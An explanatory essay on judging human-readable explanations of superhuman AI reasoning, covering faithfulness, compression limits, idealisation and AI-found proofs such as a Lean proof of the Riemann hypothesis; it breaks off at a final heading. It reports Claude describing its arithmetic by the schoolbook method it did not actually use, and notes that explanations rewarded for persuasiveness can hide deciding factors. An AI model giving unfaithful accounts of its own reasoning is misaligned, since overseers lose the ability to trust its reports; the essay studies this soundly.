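# What human-level explanations of superhuman AI reasoning leave out, and how to judge them

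## What is being explained, and what would make the explanation good

Explainable AI, or interpretability, is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Its results range from a one-sentence comment on a single decision to detailed measurements of the numbers inside a program as it runs. Explanations are harder to judge when a system does a task better than the best people. A person may follow an explanation of such a system's choice and learn something from it, but still have no way to tell whether it mentions what determined the choice.

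### One chess move and three questions

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself. When the opposing king has castled kingside, the program often advances its h-pawn, which starts on the edge of the board, to h6. Chess masters noticed this habit, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) repeats their interpretation that the pawn restricts the enemy king. A white pawn on h6 attacks g7, which is next to the castled king's usual square, so the king cannot move there. The interpretation is true and a club player can use it, but how much it explains depends on what the listener wanted to know.

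Why the move is good is a question about chess, and the answer lies in what the move makes possible and what it prevents in the positions that can follow. A useful answer therefore compares the move with an alternative. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) takes this form from psychology, where research finds that people's explanations answer "Why P rather than Q?" The answer need not mention the engine, because the h-pawn would restrict the king just as much if a beginner had pushed it by accident.

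Explaining how the engine arrived at the move means describing a computation. A chess engine generates possible continuations, scores the positions at the end of them, and picks the move that comes out best against the strongest replies. Two engines can reach the same move through different computations. Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that people had written, while AlphaZero used a scoring function it had learned from games against itself. If both had pushed the h-pawn, the remark about the king would be equally true of both moves, but it might correspond to a term in Deep Blue's formula and to nothing in AlphaZero, or the reverse.

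A useful explanation for the engine's operator also depends on the operator. Stockfish 18, the strongest engine of 2026, evaluates millions of positions per second, far too many for anyone to read. Weld and Bansal ask how to summarise a whole branch of such a search briefly, and observe that the right summary depends on which alternative the listener has in mind. It also depends on what the listener already knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the system hold a conversation, keep track of what the user understands, and teach unfamiliar concepts step by step. The paper acknowledges that the conversation may miss important behaviour, which makes it a poor fit for high-stakes cases where the system might deceive.

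People who argue about whether AI systems can explain themselves often have different questions in mind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends the systems by arguing that their critics equate explaining with tracing a mechanism. It argues that a justification can be correct because it fits the structure of the subject, and that humans have no access to the mechanism of their own brains either. This is a fair defence of an answer about chess, but it offers little to an operator who asks how the engine works in order to learn when it will fail. Press and Golubev score explanations by whether the chess ideas carry over to new positions, and they state that the score does not measure whether those ideas reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

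### Looking inside a network

AlphaZero's scoring function is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. The arithmetic is done in stages called layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that step. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. If a user asks afterwards why the model gave its answer, the reply is a self-explanation. The network generates both in the same way as the rest of its text, and neither is a direct record of its activations.

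Researchers commonly use probes and interventions to study a network's internal states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given concept, such as "this king is in danger", from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but it does not show that the network uses that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, removing that information must hurt the network's performance, and adding it where it does not belong must make the network err in the expected way.

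A standard example of an intervention comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, value this design because the test is separate from the explanation. If the explanation about Texas had been wrong, the effect it predicted would not have appeared. They also note a weakness, which is that the researchers located "Texas" in a substitute network they had trained to imitate Claude but observed the effect of the swap in Claude's own output.

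### Plausible, faithful, complete

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the people who read it. Faithfulness is whether the explanation's statements about the process are true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularize this pair of terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they complained that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting faithfulness. Completeness is whether an explanation includes every factor that would change the answer to the question at hand, over a stated range of cases.

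Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it yields the same outputs as the model. A program that always chose AlphaZero's moves would meet this condition however it chose them. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. At each layer *i*, the state *sᵢ* that follows from the explanation must be close to the network's activation *xᵢ*, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

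An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful to the reasoning it describes. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But Claude's explanation of its own reasoning described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which correctly shows why the answer is 95 but is not how Claude reached it. Anthropic suggests this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

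The explanation in the Dallas case is faithful but incomplete. "It identified the state as Texas, then took the capital of Texas" describes steps that the intervention supported, but Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also found that Claude declines questions by default, and that a pattern of activity for familiar names switches the refusal off. Claude would say which sport Michael Jordan plays but decline to answer for the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers turned on the "known answer" pattern by hand, Claude stated that Batkin plays chess. If something similar operates for places, the two-step story about Dallas leaves out a factor that decides whether Claude answers at all. The omission would hardly matter if the explanation had to cover only famous American cities, but it would matter if it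 also had to cover towns the model barely knows, so a claim that an explanation is complete has to specify the range of cases it covers.

A complete explanation of a neural network's output is easy to produce if people don't need to understand it, because the network's weights and every arithmetic operation it performs leave nothing out. One network from the Leela Chess Zero engine has 240 million weights and 15 layers. Each layer holds 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes 983,040 numbers for a single position, before any search. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take about eleven days and would not help the reader understand the move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the whole field odd because researchers know every part of a neural network exactly and can rerun it at will, but still do not understand it.

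Weld and Bansal conclude from cases like these that a full trace is far too complex to understand, while "*any* simplification sacrifices faithfulness". The second claim is too strong if faithfulness means that the statements made are true. The sentence about Texas is very simple, and its brevity made it incomplete but not false. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes the same conflict between deep and simple explanations, and it distinguishes incomplete accounts from fabricated ones. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the same distinction for chains of thought. They argue that a network's computation runs in many places at once, so a linear account in words must leave some of it out, and a missing factor does not by itself prove the account false. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it is little help to an operator who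 relies on the account in a case where the missing factor decides the outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because every explanation loses information and only approximates the model, a determined critic will always find some input where it differs from the model, so calling it "unfaithful" means little. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

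Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without it does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight misstated what the model had relied on. The remaining option is to use indirect measures, but these are not conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

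### Better than the best people, at what?

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a stated task. Chess engines meet that standard by a wide margin, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list Go and poker. Competitive programming is a recent addition. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The winner among nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The olympiad is for school students, so the result doesn't extend to all working programmers.

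Research mathematics has no official ranking, but a single result can go beyond what anyone had achieved. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that experts had believed the conjecture for eighty years.

The same kind of general-purpose system can be unremarkable at chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls chess engines "silent experts" because they play at a superhuman level but give no reasons. Language models readily give reasons, but they are much weaker players. On the paper's rating scale, GPT-5.6-Sol was rated 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 2201, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. A language model that comments on an engine's move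 is therefore explaining the play of a far stronger player.

The evidence from inside Claude has the opposite limitation because it comes from tasks any adult can do, such as adding 36 and 59 or looking up the capital of Texas. It shows that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can misdescribe the process behind a correct answer, but not how often that happens on tasks beyond human ability.

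The level of the task matters because people ordinarily check an explanation by redoing the reasoning. A teacher who doubts a pupil's account works the problem and sees where the two differ. A chess master who analyses the h-pawn advance and disagrees with the engine mostly learns that their own analysis is probably wrong. Following the engine's main line helps a little, but the master still relies on the engine to judge which positions along the way are better. Proofs are easier to check, since a person can verify a step that no person would have found. Nine mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture and translated it into human mathematical language. Most decisions come without a proof, and for those Park warns that "fluency is not transparency". Even when people can redo the work, as with the schoolbook method that gives 95, they confirm only that the answer is right.

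An explanation that people can follow may leave out the deciding factor for any of three reasons. It may be too short to include it. People may have no concept for a distinction that the target system (the system being explained) makes; the set of such distinctions is the concept gap. Or the explanation may have been selected because people accept it, for instance by a training process that rewarded convincing explanations. Researchers can test for these omissions in four ways that do not depend on a reader's approval. They can try to rebuild an activation from the text that describes it (reconstruction). They can measure how well someone who has the explanation predicts what the system does on other inputs (simulatability). They can check whether the stated reasons hold in cases that were not used to write them. And they can change what the explanation names, in the input or inside the network,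 and see whether the output changes with it.

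## What a shorter account loses, and when the loss matters

An explanation can leave out the deciding factor just because it is short, even if the explainer is honest and the reader has every concept needed. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) describes explanations as lossy compression, which shortens a message by discarding detail that the receiver cannot recover. Too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can usefully contain. That limit stays fixed as models grow, so Sarkar concludes that explanations of larger models have to discard more.

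### The argument from compression

Discarded detail matters only if the system's behaviour depends on it. The argument that some of it must matter has three premises:

1. The system's choice depends on many distinctions between cases.
2. An account that a person can read names few of them.
3. The distinctions it names do not settle the ones it leaves out.

The system therefore treats some cases differently even though the account describes them the same way. An account that names ten yes-or-no factors can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. If an eleventh factor also affects the choice, the system will choose differently in different cases of at least one of those kinds.

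Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that someone who reads English without a break at 238 words per minute takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A fairly small language model, with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or seven years of reading. Memory is even more limited. The record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

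The choice may not depend on so many distinctions, because a network can be much larger than the rule it follows. Sarkar cites the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. He also points out that individual weights and activations may be the wrong level of detail. Engineers, for example, predict the flow of water with equations that ignore its molecules. The Leela chess network computes nearly a million numbers across its layers for one position, but it uses them to choose among a few dozen legal moves, so most differences in those numbers must have no effect on the move chosen. This doesn't show that a short text can describe the differences that do matter.

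A shorter account also loses nothing when the distinctions it leaves out always coincide with the ones it names. For example, if thunder and lightning always occur together in some place, a rule for that place that mentions thunder doesn't need to mention lightning.

### A theorem about every input

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the argument exact by measuring program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K(f)*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao treats the AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. He proves that if *K(g)* < *K(f)* − *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then *g* differs from *f* on at least one input.

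The result is close to a restatement of the definition of *K(f)*, the length of the shortest program for *f*. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the two would be the same function, so any program for *g* would also be a program for *f* and could not be shorter than *K(f)*.

It also depends on some strong assumptions. Rao requires an explanation to give an output for every possible input, and a remark such as "the pawn restricts the king" doesn't do that. "Interpretable" means only "short", but a short program can be very hard to understand. There is also no general method for computing *K(f)*, so there is no general way to calculate how far a given explanation falls below it.

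The theorem's main practical limitation is that it guarantees only one disagreement. It does not establish how many there are or how often they come up, and the one input might be a chess position that no game will ever reach. Rao also states a lemma that every explanation simpler than the system has an average error above zero, but this fails when some inputs never occur. For example, a program might follow a one-line rule on every input it will ever receive and a long arbitrary table on all the others. Its Kolmogorov complexity would be very high, but the one-line rule would describe its behaviour in use without error.

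Rao also considers random functions, whose yes-or-no answer for each input is unrelated to the others, and states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim covers too wide a range of lengths. An explanation could store 60 percent of the table and answer "yes" everywhere else, and it would be wrong on only about 20 percent of the inputs. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length. Even within that limit, the result has little relevance to trained systems, which perform well on new inputs only because their tasks contain regularities that random functions lack.

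Rao's paper also shows that explanations can be shorter when the inputs that actually occur fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, because the length needed then depends on that smaller part. His example is data with 1,000 dimensions that lie close to a surface with 10, where the length needed grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. An explanation that has to hold only near one input can be shorter still. He leaves a fuller treatment of input distributions to future work. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, explanations people can understand and negligible error. That conclusion depends on measuring error at the worst input, so it doesn't apply to a regulator who cares about the average error on real cases.

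Suzuki and Wang prove a newer theorem that brings in how well the system performs. They show that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness, by which they mean that someone could recompute the system's output probabilities from the explanation to any precision. Their inequality says roughly that

(how surprising the right answer is to the AI) + (length of the explanation) ≥ (complexity of the right answer, given the question).

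A completely faithful explanation gives the probability of every answer, and a person could use those probabilities to encode the right answer compactly. The explanation and the encoded answer together describe the right answer, so their combined length cannot be less than the length of its shortest description.

The theorem applies mainly to systems with long outputs, such as essays or images. A chess move fits in about a dozen bits, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square where it lands, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality rules out almost nothing. Suzuki and Wang allow internal states to count as part of the output, which would make even a chess system's output long. They also state that the theorem covers only complete faithfulness and leaves partly faithful explanations open. They advise explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application.

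### Counting how often the account is wrong

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, deals with the average case. Let *Y* be the system's choice and *Ŷ* the choice that a reader would expect from the account. Let *d* be a penalty for each mismatch between them, and *D* the largest average penalty the reader will tolerate. The theory asks for

*R(D)* = min *I(Y; Ŷ)*, over all accounts for which the average of *d(Y, Ŷ)* is at most *D*.

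Here *I(Y; Ŷ)* is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing *Ŷ* gives about *Y*. *R(D)* is the smallest amount of information per case that an account can carry while keeping its average penalty within *D*. It measures how much the reader learns about each choice, not the number of words in the account.

A hypothetical system chooses between A and B using two factors that people can name. A further pattern, *z*, appears in 3 percent of cases, independently of everything else, and always reverses the choice. If an account of the system mentions only the two factors, a reader who applies it to 1,000 cases will predict the system's choice correctly about 970 times and wrongly about 30 times.

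If A and B are equally common, learning the choice gives the reader exactly 1 bit. A reader with a 3 percent chance of being wrong still lacks −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 of a bit, so the account carries about 0.81. This equals *R*(0.03) when each mismatch counts as 1, so no account with the same error rate could carry less. An error rate of 3 percent loses 19 percent of the information because the reader doesn't know which cases are the exceptions.

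| Cases that contain *z* | Choices the account matches | Information about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 bit |
| 3% | 97% | 0.81 bit |
| 10% | 90% | 0.53 bit |
| 40% | 60% | 0.03 bit |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Where *z* occurs in 40 percent of cases, the account matches only 60 percent of the system's choices, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The system and the account are the same as before, and only the mix of cases is different.

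A mismatch between the account and the system's choice is especially hard to interpret when the system is superhuman at the task. Suppose a chess engine picks move B although both factors named in the account favour move A. The engine may have blundered, or a factor the account omits, *z*, may have decided the move. A chess master who trusts the account will override the engine in exactly the cases where *z* matters.

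How long an account should be also depends on the mix of cases. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports a proposal to judge explanations along the whole curve from the most faithful to the simplest, rather than at a single point. In the example, an account with no factors matches 50 percent of choices, one with both named factors matches 97 percent, and one that also describes *z* matches all of them. Describing *z* adds 3 percentage points in the original setting but 40 in the new one. The penalty *d* matters too. If wrong expectations do the most damage in the rare cases, a reader should count those mismatches more heavily, which makes the same account worse.

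The best short account can be hard to find even when one exists. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) looks for the smallest part of an input that accounts for a network's decision, and shows that in the worst case this part is hard even to approximate. *Zorro* (2021) applies a similar idea to networks that process graphs. It keeps the parts of the input included in the explanation, fills in the rest at random, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Under this test, the two-factor account of the A-or-B system would look excellent if the random filling contained *z* 3 percent of the time, but worthless if it contained *z* 50 percent of the time.

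### Leaving things out on purpose

Scientists routinely leave things out of their explanations and often include statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules exerted no forces on one another. Real molecules do exert such forces, but at low pressure and high temperature the forces barely affect the result. Philosophers of science call a deliberate falsehood like this an idealisation.

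Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses work by Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Michael Strevens to defend AI explanations that are only approximately right. Elgin and Strevens both hold that an idealisation can indicate what is irrelevant. When a physicist sets the forces between molecules to zero, a competent reader knows this is false and understands that the forces make no important difference. Potochnik goes further and thinks that complex systems contain so many causes that an explanation may suppress real ones to bring out the pattern its audience cares about. One of her examples, a model of why vampire bats share food, assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

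Strevens and Potochnik would judge the missing *z* differently. Strevens allows an explanation to distort only factors that make no difference, and *z* reverses the choice whenever it appears. By his standard, the explanation can leave out *z* only in the 97 percent of cases where *z* is absent. On Potochnik's view, the account could still be good overall, because the patterns she has in mind allow exceptions.

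Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method for explaining single decisions of a classifier. It makes many altered copies of an input, records how the classifier labels each one, and fits a simple weighted sum of features to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Critics call the result a rationalisation, because the weighted sum works nothing like the original network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher grants both points but denies that they rule out real understanding, since the ideal gas law has the same two defects. In one case he cites, a classifier seemed able to distinguish wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. That explanation is short and describes the network imperfectly, but it is what a developer needed to know.

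*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts only part of this defence. It argues that such methods can give people some understanding of a model as a subject, but not of why the model does what it does. The A-or-B example is an easier case than LIME in this respect, because the system in that example does use the two named factors. LIME's weighted sum only imitates the network, so the factors it names may not be the ones the network uses.

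### When an omission is harmless

The philosophers' examples suggest that an omission is harmless if, in the cases that matter, the omitted factor makes no difference to the question asked. Harmlessness depends on the question because people want explanations for different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to make crude changes to a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

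Suppose someone asks why the system picked A rather than B in a case without *z*. The two factors explain the choice, and adding "and *z* was absent" would change nothing as long as the question concerns only cases like this one. In a case with *z*, the same account is useless because the two factors favour the option that the system rejected. Someone who uses the account to predict the system's next thousand choices can expect about 30 errors, so the omission is harmful by the strict criterion. A reader who can tolerate 50 errors may still accept the omission, provided *z* stays at 3 percent. For anyone deciding whether to use the system where *z* occurs in 40 percent of cases, the omission is harmful by any reasonable standard.

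In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute capped the modelled spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The cap overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it. Both models contain falsehoods, but the 5-kilometre cap changed the answer to a question people were using the model to settle.

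Sullivan proposes three tests for omissions in AI explanations. The first requires the account and the system to give the same output for every input. The two-factor account fails because its output differs from the system's in 3 percent of cases in the original setting. The second test removes the supposedly irrelevant features from a single case and checks that the decision stays the same. The account fails this test in every case with *z* and passes in all others. The third requires only that a rule hold with a probability above some threshold. If the rule is that the account agrees with the system, the account passes at a threshold of 95 percent in the original setting, but it fails at any threshold above 60 percent where *z* is common.

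Sullivan finds that the leading methods, including LIME, are at risk of failing these standards. In one comparison she cites, the best method matched the system it explained only about 85 percent of the time. She also warns that an omission can suit one purpose and not another. Advice to a rejected loan applicant might reasonably list only what the applicant can change, such as existing debt. The same list would be deceptive as an account of the decision if the applicant's race had been the largest influence.

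### When the reader does not know which cases matter

The gas law works well partly because physicists know that it breaks down at high pressure and have a more accurate equation to use when it does. Sullivan points out that readers of AI explanations often know neither where the simplifications are nor how the system works. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly argues that approximate models serve experts well over a restricted domain but can mislead a lay reader who takes them for a description of how the system functions.

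*Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* describes a real case in which the mix of patients mattered. A model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, although any doctor would expect the opposite. The researchers who checked the data concluded that the asthma patients had typically been getting prompt and aggressive treatment for their lungs. The model was highly accurate on test data from the same source, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that treatment. The model was not superhuman, and treatment was missing from the model itself, not just from an explanation of it. Still, treatment plays the part of *z* here, because a rule that ignores it works only until the mix of patients changes.

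Doctors could spot this problem because they could see the effect of asthma in the model and knew enough to find it absurd. In the A-or-B example, the reader has no name for *z* and cannot count how often it occurs. A few spot checks will not reliably reveal the problem. If the account and the system's choice differ in 3 percent of cases, someone who compares them in 20 random cases has a 54 percent chance of finding no mismatch. With 100 cases, the chance is still about 5 percent.

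Weld and Bansal recommend interactive explanations, which let readers ask for more detail until they are satisfied. This helps a reader who already suspects that something is missing, but a reader who has seen 20 matches in a row has little reason to ask. The explainer can do more by adding an error rate and describing the cases it is based on, for example "matched 97 percent of choices in last year's cases; the exceptions are unexplained". This takes one sentence and requires no understanding of *z*.

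The reader can repeat the comparison in a new setting before relying on the account there. If *z* occurs in 40 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no mismatch in ten random cases is below 1 percent. Nobody has to judge whether the system chose well, so the check works even for systems that are superhuman at the task. Researchers can also measure how much of a single activation is preserved when it is translated into text, and they can sometimes bound how much of a computation an explanation leaves out.

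The comparison requires a sample of future cases, and these may change after the system goes into use. Weld and Bansal list spam detection and online advertising among the areas where this is common, because people adapt to the system. A spammer who discovers *z* by chance can put it in every message, and the 97 percent measured on last year's mail then no longer applies to new mail.

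## Results that are known to be correct before anyone understands them

A reader of a short account usually has to judge at once whether the system's choice is right and whether the account gives the reason for it. In a few fields, a calculation can settle the first question completely but not the second. Chess endings and computer-checked proofs are the clearest examples, and both include results that no person had reached unaided.

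### Chess endings without a known reason

An endgame table lists the outcome of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The program that builds one learns nothing from examples. It starts from the positions in which a king is already checkmated and works backwards. Let *d(p)* be the number of single moves, by either side, between position *p* and a forced mate. Then

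- *d(p)* = 0 if the defender is checkmated in *p*;
- *d(p)* = 1 + the smallest *d* among the next positions, if the attacker is to move;
- *d(p)* = 1 + the largest *d* among the next positions, if the defender is to move.

Positions from which the attacker cannot force mate count as infinite. Anyone who follows the table plays these endings perfectly, which is better than the best human players can do.

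Some endings also have a short explanation. When a lone king chases a pawn, players imagine a square whose side is the pawn's path to promotion. If the king can step inside the square, it catches the pawn. That rule replaces many table entries. The longest forced mate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves, or 1,097 single moves by the two sides, and some known eight-piece wins are longer. No comparable rule exists for these long wins. The attacker's first move is right because every alternative takes longer or gives up the win. That is true because of the positions that follow, and the same reasoning applies to each of those positions until checkmate.

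These wins may be brute facts, as some people conclude, with no reason behind them that is shorter than the calculation, like the billionth digit of π. But nobody has proved it, and the wins would look the same if players had missed a pattern. The claim also needs careful wording, because the tables are simple by Rao's measure of program length. They fill many terabytes, but the rules of chess and the three lines above fit on a few pages. People still lack a reason they could use at the board instead of the calculation.

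### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers *s*. It states that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this implies the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from the expected pattern.

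On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Alpöge had also produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he considered it unreadable and published only the code. He had guided the early work, but he acknowledged that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

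Certifying the proof took one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave four grounds for the certification in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

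*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. A person has to understand those two files, but a machine can check the rest without anyone following the argument.

Others also checked the proof. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. That check also covered the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions and which the communities' certificate leaves out.

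About three hours before the certificate appeared, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The checks answered the second objection about as well as anyone can for a long proof, but they had no bearing on whether anyone understood it.

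### What the shortening removed

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively soon. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and it passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. So more than 99 percent of the original length was unnecessary to prove the theorems.

Very little of that code was unused. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use. This removed about 8 percent of the code at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. Most of the rest builds tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib lacked.

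Sernau succeeded by expanding the definitions into one long, flat argument, looking for simplifications that spanned the original files, and condensing the result again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, which let him drop the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, another question in number theory. The short proof therefore differs in part from the original. Someone who understood it would know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but might still not know how Claude's original argument worked.

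The episode also shows that the length of a known proof can mislead. The first proof found sets only an upper limit on how long a reason has to be, and so does the 76,000-line proof. Anyone who called the hypothesis a brute fact on November 21 because its only known proof ran to millions of lines would have been shown wrong within the week. Someone could also find a shorter explanation for the 549-move checkmate, though no one has so far.

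The line count for the compact edition somewhat understates its length. With comments and blank lines, the edition has 113,000 lines, and it relies on Mathlib, which has roughly 2.5 million by Jay's comparison. Sernau's team also released an edition for human readers, with documentation and a guide. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition, so the shortest version is evidently not the easiest to read. At the time of release, no mathematician had read the whole proof in either form.

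### How far people have got

Explanations for people began to appear within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three sentences. The outline is easy enough to follow. The proof shows that, over long stretches of numbers *x*, certain sums over the primes never exceed *x* to the power ½ + 9*ε*, where *ε* can be as small as one likes. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make such a sum swing by an amount that grows like *x*⁰·⁶. With *ε* = 0.01 the bound is *x*⁰·⁵⁹, which the swing would exceed for large enough *x*, so no such zero can exist. The same reasoning excludes every real part above ½, and a symmetry of the function then excludes those below ½.

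The whole outline depends on the ceiling but doesn't explain why the ceiling holds. For that, the summary can only name tools: chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", Galois representations, and bounds of a kind that comes from Iwasawa theory. It does say plainly that this is the difficult part, but a reader who missed that remark could follow the two easy steps and feel that they had understood the proof.

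Rubinstein's much longer guide, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, stops at the same place. Its 265 pages deduce the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two estimates. The guide proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It acknowledges this and lists what remains to be written, so the omission is harmless to readers who only want to know which steps the argument depends on. Lectures have also started. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, in Plus Maths, reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Thorne's talk on December 1.

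Other AI-assisted proofs are easier to read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results by how "digested" they were on the day he wrote. The first, about equations for fluids without friction, had both a human-readable paper and a Lean proof. The second, about fluids with friction, had a paper whose strategy was broadly clear, but it still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Tao took some comfort in having a human author to ask, though that author, Alpöge, says he was not an expert in the parts where Claude had gone ahead of him.

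The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which AI proved earlier in November, provides a sharper contrast. It concerns polynomials in many yes-or-no variables that only take values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has a low degree and is not nearly constant, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on its value. This limits how much less of the data a quantum computer can read than an ordinary computer on most inputs. Experts have read and understood the proof, so they can ask which step would fail for a slightly different class of polynomials, a question that a certificate alone doesn't help with.

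### Does a checked proof settle the question?

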